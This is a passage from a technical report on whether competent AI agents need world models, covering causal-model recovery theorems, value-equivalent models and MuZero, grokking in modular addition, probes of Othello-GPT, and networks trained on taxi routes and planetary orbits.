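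Now suppose that everyone on the ward has received a certain drug, and that an observer adds more and more patients who are known to be infected. If the doctor starts isolating people when the newcomers make up one-sixth of the ward, the drug must leave 20% of the other patients infected, because

1/6 + (5/6 × 0.2) = 1/3.

If a similar test on an untreated ward gives a figure of 50%, the doctor's decisions imply that the drug cures infections. If the figure is still 50% after all the patients have taken a fever reducer, the decisions imply that fever does not cause the infection. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, describes the proof as repeated searches of this kind for a switching point.

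A model can still be recovered if the agent's decisions fall slightly short of the best, but the model's errors grow roughly in proportion to the shortfall, and it may omit weak causal links. The theorem has exceptions only in finely balanced environments, for example where a variable changes the spread of the score without changing its average.

A more serious limitation is that the agent's decision must not affect the variables in the environment. This holds for a doctor who only classifies patients, but not for a caretaker who opens vents. Richens and Everitt expect the result can be extended to such cases. They also require the agent to cope with changes to every variable, and expect that an agent able to cope with fewer would still have part of the causal model.

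Richens and colleagues point out that an agent needs more knowledge to cope with new environments than with new goals. Suppose that pressing a button turns on both a fan and an indicator light within the same time step nine times out of ten, and otherwise turns on neither. These probabilities are the same whether the fan's motor powers the indicator or the indicator's circuit switches on the fan. An agent that knows them can plan for any goal in the building as it is. But if someone removes the indicator, the agent has to know which device depends on the other to predict whether the fan will still run.

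Even an agent that meets the conditions of both theorems cannot answer some questions about causes. Suppose a heater's low and high settings each warm a room on half of all mornings. This morning someone chose the low setting and the room stayed cold. If the two settings always work on the same mornings, the high setting would also have failed, but if they always work on opposite mornings, it would have worked. In both cases, each setting has a one-half probability of warming the room. Nayebi proves that even perfect transition probabilities do not, in general, determine the answers to such questions unless the result of every action is certain. An agent with the right probabilities can say how likely the high setting would be to work tomorrow, but it may fail Woodward's test of understanding because it cannot say whether that setting would have worked this morning.

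### From information to understanding

In a paragraph titled "No competence without understanding", Richens and Everitt argue that robust control requires understanding, in the sense of having learned a causal model. They were thinking partly of systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures accurately but, according to a study they cite, has not improved scientists' understanding of how proteins fold. They hope that people will be able to extract causal models from sufficiently robust systems and learn from them, though the understanding gained this way would be people's own.

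Richens and colleagues made a weaker claim in 2025. They did not say that the agent uses the model to plan, and they made no claims about what it knows. *Math for AI safety* makes a similar point about the 2024 theorem, which leaves open how, or whether, the causal model is represented inside the agent. The survey adds that the method for recovering causal models assumes unlimited, exact access to the policy, and that it is an open problem how many observations of an agent's actual choices would be enough.

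The observer of the lamps needs only a list of the possible states and actions, and only has to find where the colour changes and divide by the number of attempts. Any information in the result about the valve therefore comes from the agent, unlike in the case of Virgo and colleagues' thermostat, where the observer supplies the model.

The bigger problem is that a lookup table like Block's would pass the same test. The experiment's environment has 2,000 transition probabilities. With 25 attempts, only the values of k from 0 to 24 matter, since green always wins at 25. A list of 2,000 × 25 = 50,000 lamp colours therefore covers every either-or goal in the proof. Another 380 entries are enough to steer the agent from any state to any other. The whole list takes up less than seven kilobytes.

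If the entries in this list are right, an agent that looks up its choices there makes the best choice every time, and an observer can recover a world model from the agent. Yet the agent has no entry for a goal such as being in a particular state exactly three steps from now. It contains the information needed to plan for that goal but cannot use it. Similarly, anyone could work out the formula for falling objects from LOOK-UP's table, but the program itself cannot. If understanding means having a model that the system can use, these theorems do not show that a competent agent understands.

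The theorems also don't show that the agent has compressed anything. In the list of lamp colours, each run of 25 is red up to some point and green after it, so recording where the colour changes would be enough. There are 26 possible places, which takes log₂ 26, or about 4.7 bits, instead of 25. The whole list could shrink from 50,000 bits to about 9,400 without any loss, but the theorem holds for both the long list and the short one.

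The theorem implies a lower limit on the size of a general agent. A short, fixed procedure turns the agent's policy into a world model, so no description of the policy can be much shorter than the shortest description of that model. A claim about compression would need an upper limit, which the theorem does not provide.

In Nayebi's similar theorem about memory, agents must keep the distinctions that matter for their tasks, but unlike Wentworth's controller, they can also store any amount of other information. To prove that two successful agents must have equivalent memories, Nayebi must also assume that neither stores more than its tasks require.

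The argument from size can provide an upper limit. The theorem, as Richens and colleagues state it, assumes success at every goal up to depth n, although the proof uses only a small selection of those goals. By Cifuentes's count, an environment with 20 states and 5 actions has roughly 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or 10³⁰¹, goals of depth five with just two alternatives. A table of them would be even larger than Levesque's Book A, so a real agent that succeeded at all of them would have to exploit regularities. If it also succeeded at much deeper goals, an observer could recover accurate transition probabilities from its choices.

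Such an agent would come much closer to understanding than the seven-kilobyte list does, because it would base its choices on something fairly compact that contained the information in a world model. We would still have to examine its inner workings to learn whether it stored that information in a form it could use for anything else. But success at every goal is a very strong assumption, and even the small agents in the experiment did not meet it.

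## Reinforcement-learning agents that model only what affects reward

Most reinforcement-learning agents train for a single reward, not for the huge range of goals that the theorems about general agents assume. Many features of the environment don't affect that reward, and an agent with limited memory may do better if its model leaves them out.

### A robot and two landings

Suppose a delivery robot starts in the lobby of the office block. It can take the left lift to the north landing, take the right lift to the south landing, or wait in the lobby and earn nothing. From either landing, its only move is into the mail room, which earns 10 points and ends the trip.

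The *value* of a state is the total reward the robot can expect from then on, with later rewards counting for less. If each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ of 0.9, each landing has a value of 10 points, and taking either lift from the lobby has a value of 0.9 × 10 = 9.

The robot could use a model that merges the two landings into one state, "upstairs". In this model, both lifts lead upstairs, and the next move earns 10 points. The model correctly values each lift at 9 points, so the robot plans perfectly. The model also gives the right value for every other policy, such as waiting for three steps and then taking a lift.

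One day the north landing is wet, and the robot loses 50 points for crossing it. The left lift is now worth 0.9 × (10 − 50) = −36, while the right lift is still worth 9. The merged model has only one number for "upstairs", so it gives both lifts the same value. If the robot keeps using the old number, it will choose a lift at random and get −13.5 points on average. If it uses −15, the average for the two landings, it will calculate −13.5 for both lifts and stay in the lobby forever. A robot whose model kept the landings separate would need only the new penalty to choose the lift on the right.

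### When two models are interchangeable

Grimm's group worked out the general condition under which such a model is good enough. Many learning algorithms calculate values by repeating a step called a *Bellman update*. They start with any function v that assigns a number to each state. For a policy π, the update replaces v(s) with

expected reward in s + γ × expected v(s′),

where s′ is the next state. Repeated often enough, the updates arrive at the true values for that policy. According to Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, two models are *value equivalent* for a set of policies and a set of functions if they give the same updates for every policy and function in those sets.

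The robot's original job shows how little this can require. The lobby is worth 9, each landing 10, and the mail room 0 because the trip is over. For the left lift, a model has to give the correct expected value of the next state, which is 10. No state is worth more than 10, so the lift in the model must always lead to a landing, but it can go north always, never or half the time. On the day of the wet floor, the north landing is worth −40, and so the expected value after the left lift is also −40. If the same model must work on that day too, its left lift must always go north, because no other model gives that value.

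Each additional function narrows the choice in this way. Of the 2,000 transition probabilities in an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, 1,900 can vary freely, because each group of 20 must add up to 1. With m sufficiently different policies and k sufficiently different functions, Grimm and colleagues prove that the number left undetermined is at most

20 × (100 − mk).

Five policies and 10 functions leave at most 1,000 undetermined, and five policies and 20 functions leave none. One policy with 20 functions could leave as many as 1,600, since a single policy does not reveal the effect of each action separately. Only the true model works for all policies and all functions, so if it is too complex for the agent to represent, no model available to the agent will work for all of them.

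The researchers limited how complex a model could be and compared two ways of fitting it, one aimed at correct value updates and the other at the most accurate prediction of the next state. In three small tasks, including balancing a pole on a cart, the models fitted to value updates led to better policies, especially when model complexity was tightly limited.

### What remains with one reward

Any function v can be treated as a reward for arriving in each state, so requiring a model to be accurate for every function is much like requiring it to be accurate for every possible reward. An agent with one reward needs far less from its model. *Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) requires only that a model give each policy its correct total value under the actual reward.

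Under this weaker condition, many models usually qualify, including the robot's merged model, even when a model must give the correct value for every policy. The researchers prove that the best policy in any such model is also the best policy in the real environment, and that correct values for all deterministic policies are enough to guarantee this. In their example, a model of a grid divided into four rooms often moved the agent diagonally, which was impossible in the real grid. The model's errors balanced out, so every policy had the same value as in the real grid.

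An agent can therefore plan perfectly for one reward, over any number of steps, with a model that is badly wrong about what its actions do. This is consistent with the theorems that general agents need a world model, because those theorems apply only to agents with many varied goals.

Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, connected the two cases by asking how many rewards it takes to fix a world model. They studied agents that learn Q-values, where Q(s, a) is the total reward the agent expects if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. Researchers usually call these agents model-free, because they never predict the next state. The answer depends on the environment:

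- If there are finitely many states and each action has a certain result, the exact Q-values for almost any single reward are enough, because almost any reward gives every state a different value.
- If results are partly random, almost any set of rewards is enough as long as there are at least as many rewards as states.
- A single reward is not enough in general, even if one knows the values of all policies under all discount factors.

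Exceptions to the first result are common in practice. When reward is given only at a goal, all places equally far from it have the same value, as the robot's landings do. But if the robot lost an extra hundredth of a point to wear at the north landing, the exact Q-values would be enough to tell where each lift goes.

Letcher and colleagues also trained agents to move a simulated two-jointed arm so that its fingertip reached one of four positions. A separate program then adjusted a candidate model until it was consistent with an agent's Q-values. The Q-values were rough, with a normalised error of 0.57, but the recovered model's error was only 0.00012. New policies trained with the recovered model were close to optimal for goals the agent had never had, such as turning the joints at a certain speed. The theory did not guarantee this, because in a continuous space it would have required infinitely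 many goals of this kind.

This is better evidence than the earlier experiment with randomly generated environments, because here the agent had no built-in model. The models recovered from larger networks that earned more reward were also more accurate. But the agent could not pursue a goal about speed because, as with the list of lamp colours, it held the information in a form it could not use. A second program, which knew the reward functions, had to recover the model and plan with it.

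The recovery method may also account for some of the result. In a task where a car must build up speed to climb a hill, the researchers recovered one model from an agent trained on positions and another from an agent trained on speeds. The two models were about 42 times closer to each other than to the truth, so most of their remaining error probably comes from something the two set-ups shared.

### How MuZero learns

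Earlier agents that planned with a learned model had mostly tried to predict the next state or the next image. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, introduced MuZero, an agent from the company DeepMind that does neither. It has three neural networks:

1. The first turns recent observations, such as the board or the screen, into an internal state, which is an array of numbers.
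2. The second takes an internal state and a possible move, and returns the expected reward and the next internal state.
3. The third takes an internal state and returns its value and a policy, meaning a probability for each move.

To choose a move, MuZero tries many sequences of moves inside this model and favours those that lead to high values. The policy network guides which moves it tries first. The search ran 800 simulations per move in the board games and 50 in the Atari games.

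During training, the program takes a stretch of past play and turns its first position into an internal state. It then applies the second network five times, using the moves that were played. At each step it compares the predicted reward with the reward received, the predicted policy with the moves that the search preferred, and the predicted value with the final result of a board game or, in Atari, with the rewards that followed. The program adjusts all three networks together to reduce these errors.

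Training never compares MuZero's internal state with the board or the screen, so MuZero can merge two positions that have the same value and call for the same moves now and later, just as the robot's model merged the landings.

In 2019, modelling only what affects reward was enough for MuZero to match AlphaZero, DeepMind's earlier program, at chess and shogi and slightly exceed it at Go. MuZero did this without the rules that AlphaZero had been given. It also beat the previous best agent in 42 of 57 Atari games. These results are no longer records, but they still show that an agent can play at a superhuman level without being trained to represent the board.

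They do not show that the board is absent from the internal state. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024) trained versions of MuZero with an additional network that had to reconstruct the observation from the internal state. These versions played Go and Gomoku slightly better than ordinary MuZero, with mixed results in Atari. The internal state can therefore hold the board without any apparent loss in playing strength. But the reconstruction was part of the training, so this is weak evidence about what ordinary MuZero keeps.

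### Where MuZero's model fails

The proof that value-equivalent models support optimal planning requires them to give correct values for every deterministic policy. MuZero trains on its own play, and Grimm and colleagues showed only that a simplified form of its training makes the model value equivalent for the agent's own policy. When they also trained MuZero on the values of its past policies, its median Atari score improved slightly.

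*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) measured how far the model can be trusted beyond that policy. The researchers trained 30 agents to balance a pole on a cart, 30 to land a simulated spacecraft and 20 to play the Atari game Breakout. They then compared the reward that each agent's model predicted for a sequence of moves with the reward the real environment gave.

When the agent followed its own policy, its model's predictions a few steps ahead were almost exact. The errors grew as the model predicted further ahead, even within the 10 steps (5 in Breakout) over which it was trained. The researchers also tried every possible sequence of eight moves in the pole task and of four moves in the other two. The less likely an agent was to choose a sequence, the worse its model predicted the reward.

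In the pole and spacecraft tasks, models saved early in training gave large errors when used to evaluate the better policies that the same agents learned later. Such errors limit how much an agent can improve by planning, because a search using the model may pass over a good policy that the model underrates.

He and colleagues tested this by letting the search explore without suggestions from the policy network. They also replaced the value network with random play inside the model, so that the result would depend on the model itself. This search failed completely in the spacecraft task and Breakout. It worked somewhat in the pole task, but much worse than the same search with a perfect model. When they restored the policy network's suggestions, planning did better than the policy network alone in the pole and spacecraft tasks, but not in Breakout.

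The policy network therefore saves time and also keeps the search among moves that the agent would probably make anyway, where the model is most accurate. This could explain an apparently conflicting result from 2019. Schrittwieser and colleagues found that in Go, MuZero's search was as good as a search with a perfect model, even with up to 10 seconds of search time instead of the roughly 0.1 seconds used in training. Both the policy network and the value network guided that search.

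The 2023 experiments cover only three fairly simple tasks and one algorithm, and they changed the agents' policies but not their rewards. However, a new reward would normally require a new policy, and the model is least accurate for new policies. MuZero is a good example of a system that is highly competent at a fixed goal but whose model would be a poor basis for robust competence.

### Deciding which errors matter

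Even a value-equivalent model may be too large for a limited agent, which then has to accept some loss of reward. Suppose that each of eight rooms is equally likely to be draughty or not, and that a heating controller needs to know which in order to choose the right setting. A wrong setting costs 10 points in each of two large rooms and 1 point in each of six small ones. The controller guesses for any room it has no record of:

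| What the model records | Bits | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| All eight rooms | 8 | 0 |
| The two large rooms | 2 | 3 |
| Two of the small rooms | 2 | 12 |

The two-bit models compress the facts equally, and each is right about two rooms, but one loses four times as many points as the other. This difference depends entirely on the reward and can't be inferred from the number of bits.

*Rate-distortion theory* is the mathematics of how few bits are needed to keep a chosen kind of error below a given level. *Deciding What to Model* (Arumugam, 2022) applies it with loss of reward as the error. The resulting algorithm repeatedly computes a simplified version of the environment that the agent can feasibly learn, while limiting how much the simplification can worsen the agent's behaviour.

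This kind of compression explains why a limited agent models some things and not others, but it is hard to equate with understanding. If one of the small rooms became a server room where a wrong setting lost the controller 100 points, a controller that recorded only the large rooms would have a very bad model, even though the draughts had not changed.

### How much recent agents should model

In 2026 researchers were still debating how much of the environment an agent should represent. Many agents learn partly by reconstructing the images they see. *TaskSense* (2026) argues that this encourages them to keep everything in the image, even what is irrelevant to control, and proposes introducing information about the task before the image is encoded.

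Yet training on reward alone can leave out too much. Vakalis (2026), in *What a World Model Represents Is Three Questions*, made artificial images that depended on four slowly changing quantities and a large distracting pattern. When a model was trained to predict a single value, a simple readout of its internal state accounted for 10% of the variation in the four quantities, compared with 76.5% when it had to predict all four. The number of quantities that could be recovered rose from one to four as the number of independent predictions did. This is close to what the theory of value equivalence would suggest, but the result comes from a simple world built for the purpose.

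In other set-ups, Vakalis found that reconstruction or memory could supply the missing quantities without help from the reward, but prediction did not always do so. In one environment, a hidden quantity could be inferred from the sequence of observations, but a model trained to predict the next observation did not learn it, apparently because knowing it would have reduced the prediction error by only about 0.3%. The model did learn the quantity when it also had to predict it directly. This part of the study was exploratory, but it suggests that a model can predict well without learning everything that can be inferred from its data.

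Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, points out that an agent that predicts only its own internal states can do so perfectly and learn nothing if every observation produces the same state. Zhu's test for a good internal state is whether an agent using it can do as well as one using its entire history. This test allows a great deal of compression, but what can be discarded depends on the tasks the agent may have to perform.

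*MemoWM* (2026) gives an example of how much detail an agent can lose without harm. The system stores only part of each memory and uses a world model to fill in the rest. It restored 14.2% of the missing entries exactly, but the restored memories matched the originals in meaning 97% of the time. With these memories, the system answered 60.18% of questions correctly, 0.09 percentage points less than with complete memories.

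That result holds for the questions the researchers asked. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) also treats a world model's compression as relative to a task, and notes that a model for answering new visual questions may need much more detail. For the delivery robot, the extra detail is one more state, which is worth including if someone might wash the north landing.

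## Training experiments in which the true rules are known

Because the building has only four states and we know them all, we can easily see that the delivery robot's model merges two landings. Researchers have the same advantage with a trained network if they generate its training data from rules they chose. Small networks also take little compute to train, so researchers can train dozens of them, change one thing at a time, and distinguish the causes of a change from things that only accompany it.

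### Modular addition and grokking

Modular addition is addition on a clock face. On a clock with 97 hours, numbered 0 to 96, 90 + 10 = 3, because the count starts again after 96. There are 97² = 9,409 pairs of hours to add. Researchers typically train a network on a random portion of the pairs and test it on the rest.

If training uses 30% of the pairs, the network could get perfect training accuracy by storing 2,823 answers. Each answer takes log₂ 97, or about 6.6 bits, so the list takes about 18,600 bits, and it doesn't contain the answers for the other 6,586 pairs. The rule fits on one line and gives the answer for every pair. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes, the list and the rule fit the training pairs equally well, so we can't tell from training accuracy which of them a network has learned.

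In 2022 Power and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of network used in large language models, on problems like this. The networks soon got every training pair right but did no better than chance on the others. Much later in training, they began to get the others right too. The researchers called this delayed generalisation *grokking*. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, reproduced it with a 113-hour clock, using 60% of the pairs for training. Accuracy on the withheld pairs stayed low for thousands of training steps, then rose sharply to nearly 100%.

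Nanda and colleagues took such a network apart in 2023 and found that it added numbers by means of trigonometry. In outline, the procedure is as follows:

1. Turn each number into an angle, as if it were a position on the clock, and represent the angle by its cosine and sine.
2. Combine the two angles x and y with the identity cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y and the matching identity for the sine.
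3. Score each possible answer by the cosine of the difference between its own angle and the combined angle, and choose the answer with the highest score.

On a clock with seven hours, the hours are about 51.4° apart. To add 5 and 4, the procedure combines 257.1° and 205.7° to get 462.9°, which is the same direction as 102.9°, the angle of hour 2. Hour 2 therefore scores 1. Hours 1 and 3 score 0.62, and the rest have negative scores.

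On a clock with 97 hours, the hours next to the right answer would score 0.998, barely below the right answer's score of 1. The network separates them by using several frequencies. At one frequency the numbers 0 to 96 might go round the circle once, and at another 30 times. At the second frequency, the neighbours of the right answer score −0.36. Some other wrong answer will score close to 1 there, but only the right answer scores 1 at every frequency.

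The procedure doesn't depend on which pairs were in the training data, so it works for all pairs. Freeborn found traces of such a rule in his own network by breaking its table of scores down into waves. A few waves accounted for most of the network's scores, whereas an arbitrary table would have needed waves of almost every frequency and direction.

### Whether compression causes the change

A network that replaces thousands of stored answers with one rule has presumably become simpler. To check this, DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024), in *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, measured how far they could compress networks at each stage of training. A network's weights start out random and keep much of that randomness, so an ordinary file compressor would mostly measure noise. The researchers therefore first simplified the weights as far as they could without changing the training error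 by more than a fixed amount, and then compressed the result.

The measured complexity rose while the networks memorised and fell as they generalised. Without *regularisation*, a pressure towards simpler weights during training, the networks stayed complex and never generalised. In terms of description length, L(M) grew as the networks stored the answers, then shrank as the rule replaced them.

This pattern has two possible explanations. Compression might cause the generalisation, or a network might learn the rule first and then lose the stored answers that the rule makes unnecessary.

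Much of the evidence for the first explanation concerns the *weight norm*, which measures the overall size of a network's weights. The most common form of regularisation, weight decay, shrinks every weight slightly at each step. In *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026), 14 of 20 training runs had a clear gap between memorising and generalising, and the norm fell during the gap in all 14. Runs in which the norm fell faster generalised sooner.

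Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, tested this by controlling the norm directly. When they left a network alone, it generalised at nearly the same norm every time. When they held the norm fixed throughout training, the network generalised at every level they tested, but the delay grew exponentially with the norm. By their formula, raising the norm by a tenth of its usual value at generalisation roughly doubles the delay. The norm therefore affects when these networks generalise, but it doesn't have to fall to any particular level first.

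Networks trained without weight decay in *When Data Falls Short* (2025) generalised while their weight norms kept rising. The norm is also a poor stand-in for description length, since doubling every weight doubles the norm but barely lengthens the description.

Mehendale and Chopra (2026), in *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, used a measure closer to compression, the *effective rank* of a network's weight matrices. Each layer of the network multiplies its input by a matrix, a table of weights that can be broken down into separate directions of different strengths. The effective rank is roughly the number of directions that contribute substantially.

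All 29 of the transformers that grokked had memorised the training pairs within 250 steps, but they reached 95% accuracy on the withheld pairs anywhere between step 6,500 and step 21,000. The effective rank of one of the main matrices fell fastest about 900 steps after a network reached 95%, whether it got there early or late. The fall usually began somewhat earlier, but in 28 of the 29 networks it began only after accuracy on the withheld pairs had started to rise. *At-Grok Is Not Converged* (2026) found a much longer lag of about 20,000 steps for a different matrix.

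Mehendale and Chopra also forced the networks to be simple from the start of training by limiting how many directions a matrix could use. The finished transformers needed only about 13 directions in the matrix just mentioned, so a limit of 32 was more than enough to represent the rule. If low rank caused generalisation, this limit should have made it happen earlier, but networks with the limit generalised after 14,350 steps on average, compared with 14,100 for networks built the same way without it. Tighter limits made generalisation later and less reliable. When they limited the matrix that encodes the input numbers, 15 of 20 networks never generalised.

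They conclude that compression is a signature of grokking rather than its cause. The evidence is fairly strong for low rank, although they had only five networks for each limit. But limiting rank from the start also changes how a network can search for a solution, and it may need spare directions during the search even if it can drop them later. The experiment also does not settle whether a general pressure towards simplicity helps. Six of their transformers had weaker weight decay, and these memorised without ever generalising within the training time.

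That pressure isn't always necessary, though. Mehendale and Chopra trained a simpler type of network, with a single hidden layer, and it generalised at about the same time with or without weight decay. Its outputs depended on at least 122 of 128 directions in its first layer even when it got every withheld pair right, whereas the transformers' outputs came to depend on only 8 to 13 directions in each matrix.

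The difference comes partly from what each network had to produce. The transformer only had to give the right answer the highest score, and about four frequencies were enough for that. The simpler network had to output exactly 1 for the right answer and 0 for the other 96, which requires combining nearly all the possible frequencies. The simpler network still used one regular scheme for every pair, which takes far fewer bits to describe than a table of answers. A network can therefore follow a short rule while using nearly all of its directions, so effective rank doesn't capture all the compression that matters.

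### Reading the board in an Othello network

Othello is a board game for two players on an 8 × 8 board. Each new disc must trap one or more of the opponent's discs in a line between itself and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then change colour. A player has to know the colours of discs all over the board to tell which moves are legal, and a disc may have changed colour several times since it was placed.

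In 2023 Li and colleagues trained a transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in a game of Othello, given only a list of the squares played so far. They never gave it the rules or a board, but it nearly always predicted legal moves. It still did so in parts of the game that the researchers had left out of its training data, so it wasn't just repeating stored games.

To look for a board inside the network, the researchers trained *probes*, small separate programs that each predict the contents of one square from the network's internal activity. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) reports that the probes were wrong 26.2% of the time for an untrained network and 1.7% of the time for the trained one. But these probes were themselves small neural networks, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a probe of this kind might itself compute the board from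 other information in the activity.

Another group, led by Nanda, largely answered this objection. They used linear probes, which can only take a weighted sum of the network's activity, to classify each disc as "mine" or "theirs" for the player about to move. With this coding, even linear probes could read the board accurately. The coding suits the game because one rule about trapping the opponent's discs covers both players, whereas a rule in terms of black and white would need two versions.

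*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) measured how much of this success is possible without working out which discs had changed colour. A linear probe for black and white was right about 74.5% of the time, less often than a guess based only on where each disc was placed. A linear probe for "mine" and "theirs" was right 98.6% of the time, closing 92% of the gap between that guess and perfect accuracy.

Even an accurate probe shows only that the information is present, which was also true of the list of lamp colours. To find out whether the network uses the information, Li and colleagues kept the list of moves the same but changed the internal activity until the probe's output showed a different board, for example one with a disc flipped. The network's predictions shifted to moves that were legal on the altered board, even when no game could have produced that board. *MetaOthello* (2026) describes a simpler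 way to make such changes, by adding the linear probe's pattern for a square's new contents to the activity at each layer.

These interventions are the best evidence so far that a system trained only to predict can acquire an internal model and use it. A record of the present board would not be a world model, for the same reason that a wall of thermometers is not one, but the network also has to update that record. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) reports that linear probes can also read which discs the latest move flipped. The network therefore represents the effect of a move after it has been made, but this doesn't show that it works out the effects of moves that haven't been made.

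### New York taxi routes

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, got a less encouraging result with networks trained on directions for taxi journeys in New York. The networks learned to predict the next turn and almost always gave a legal one. But the street map the researchers reconstructed from the networks' routes was incoherent and included streets that could not exist. The networks also did much worse when the researchers forced them to take detours.

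A network can give nearly perfect next turns and still have a bad map, because many corners allow the same turns. If it confuses two corners where a driver can turn left or go straight on, either choice will be legal. The mistake appears only later, when the network gives a left turn where there is no street. On a familiar journey the mistake may never appear, because the network can follow patterns from similar journeys in its training data. A detour takes the taxi off those patterns, and then the network has to work out where the taxi is.

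In this report's terms, the networks were competent but not robustly competent. Their high scores did not reflect this because they counted each turn separately, and the errors in the map involved several turns at once.

### Accurate orbits and a nonsensical force law

Astronomers could predict the planets' paths from Kepler's laws before Newton explained those paths by gravity. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network trained to predict orbits would also learn about this force. They simulated ten million sequences of positions, each from a different solar system with up to ten planets, and trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict the next position.

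The network predicted orbits in new solar systems very accurately. Its average squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a baseline that always repeated the planet's last position. It could also continue an orbit for a hundred steps with little error.

The researchers then gave the network some further training, called *fine-tuning*, in which it had to predict the gravitational force on a planet. By Newton's law, the force is proportional to

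m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and its sun and r is the distance between them. They used a program that searches for a formula to describe the network's predictions. It found a different formula in each of five samples of solar systems, and none was close to Newton's. In one sample, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not depend on distance at all. When the researchers ran the same search on the predictions of a simple program that had received the true masses, distances and velocities, it recovered Newton's law every time.

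This comparison may be unfair, because the simple program was given m₁ directly, while the positions contain hardly any information about it. In the simulation, a planet is so much lighter than its sun that its mass barely affects its path. Vafa and colleagues partly addressed this by including two known forces from each test system in the fine-tuning data. The masses stay constant along an orbit, so one known force is enough to calculate the others. For example, if the force is 8 units at one distance, it is 2 units at twice that distance. However, the network had to learn those two values while training on thousands of other systems, which is harder than being given the masses.

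A second version of the experiment is more convincing. The researchers simulated pairs of bodies with similar masses, so each body noticeably affected the other's motion. In that case the positions do reveal the masses, but the network's force predictions still led to a nonsensical law, in which the force was proportional to m₁/eʳ.

*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) repeated the orbit experiment with a modified network and obtained better results. The original network had treated each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate symbols, and before training it had no information about which symbols stood for neighbouring places. The new network treated space as smooth and time as continuous, and the study varied how many past positions it could use. Given many, the network learned a Keplerian model based on the shape of the whole orbit, but given only a few, it learned a Newtonian model based on the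 force at each moment.

Someone who has a long stretch of an orbit can work out the ellipse and follow it to the next position. With only the last two positions, they know roughly how fast the planet is moving and in which direction, and must work out how gravity will change that before the next step. Both versions of the network had to predict positions, so the training task alone did not determine which model they would learn.

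### The inductive-bias probe

The force experiment tests one new task. Vafa and colleagues also developed a more general test, which they call an *inductive bias probe*. An inductive bias is a tendency to generalise from a few examples in one way and not in another. If a network trained on Othello has learned to think of a game in terms of the board, it should generalise new lessons about the game from board to board. For Othello, the test works as follows:

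1. Take many opening sequences of moves, some of which lead to the same board by different routes.
2. Toss a coin for each board and label it 0 or 1, so that all sequences leading to the same board have the same label.
3. Fine-tune a copy of the network on 100 labelled sequences.
4. Record the labels it predicts for other sequences.
5. Repeat this 100 times with new coin tosses, starting from the original network each time.
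6. Compare the predictions for pairs of sequences across all the repetitions.

The labels are random, so no single prediction is right or wrong. The researchers instead look for two patterns across predictions. Sequences that lead to the same board should receive the same label, and sequences that lead to different boards should often receive different ones. The second pattern is needed because a network that always predicted 1 would satisfy the first without distinguishing between any boards. The score for each pattern ranges from 0, for a network that provides no information, to 1.

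The transformer scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart. An untrained transformer given the same fine-tuning scored 0.71 and 0.84. By these measures, training on 20 million games did not make the network more likely to generalise based on the board. In four other types of network, training raised the first score and lowered the second.

The researchers suspected that the networks were grouping boards by the legal moves available. Two boards can differ in the colour of several discs and still allow exactly the same next moves. They therefore calculated the second score separately for pairs of different boards that shared all their legal moves and for pairs that did not:

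| Network | Same legal moves | Different legal moves |
|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.521 | 0.798 |
| LSTM | 0.519 | 0.610 |
| Transformer | 0.458 | 0.625 |
| Mamba | 0.485 | 0.729 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.553 | 0.694 |

All five networks were worse at telling two boards apart when both allowed the same legal moves. In another experiment, the researchers fine-tuned networks to predict the board. Many of the predicted boards had some discs wrong but still allowed exactly the same moves as the true board. The networks thus seem to merge boards that allow the same moves, much as a value-equivalent model merges states that make no difference to reward.

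However, boards with the same legal moves probably resemble each other in other ways too, and most learning systems produce similar outputs for similar inputs. Some of the gap in the table could come from that resemblance.

The researchers' own transfer tests also show that the networks had learned a good deal about the board. The trained transformer correctly identified whether black or white had more discs 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for the untrained one. A list of legal moves does not usually reveal which colour has more. The results are therefore compatible with the earlier evidence that people can read the board from a network's activity. A network can represent the board and use it to predict moves, yet not rely on it when learning something new from 100 examples.

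### Freeborn's fractured understanding

Freeborn proposes that mixed results like these are typical. He says a system has *systematic understanding* of a property if it contains a model that tracks the property without simply memorising it, and if it can use the model to make predictions. There must also be a stable way of matching the model's parts to things in the world. This is close to this report's definition of understanding, but he allows understanding to come in degrees and includes tacit skills such as catching a ball. He treats compression as necessary but not sufficient, because a network can also compress its data using a misleading shortcut.

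On this account, the networks that learned modular addition and Othello have systematic understanding. But Freeborn thinks that what neural networks learn usually falls short of the scientific ideal, in which a few general principles explain many different cases. His *fractured understanding hypothesis* is that they tend to acquire a patchwork of rules, each reliable in its own area and expressed in variables that don't match the natural ones. Such a network can do very well on one problem and badly on a slightly different one.

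He gives three reasons why patchworks should be common. A large network has room for them. Training improves a network in small steps, which are likely to reach a set of partial rules before a general rule. And once the partial rules work well enough, replacing them would gain little in training.

To show how much depends on the set-up, Freeborn trained two programs on Tycho Brahe's observations of Mars. The first learned to predict the planet's position in the sky directly from the date. It fitted the observations and picked up some regularities, but it contained nothing about the shape of the orbit. The second had to describe the orbit as an ellipse and learn only the ellipse's details. It estimated a period of 687.05 days (the true figure is about 687) and an eccentricity, or departure from a circle, of 0.096 (the true figure is 0.093). Freeborn acknowledges that this program started with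 much of Kepler's insight built in.

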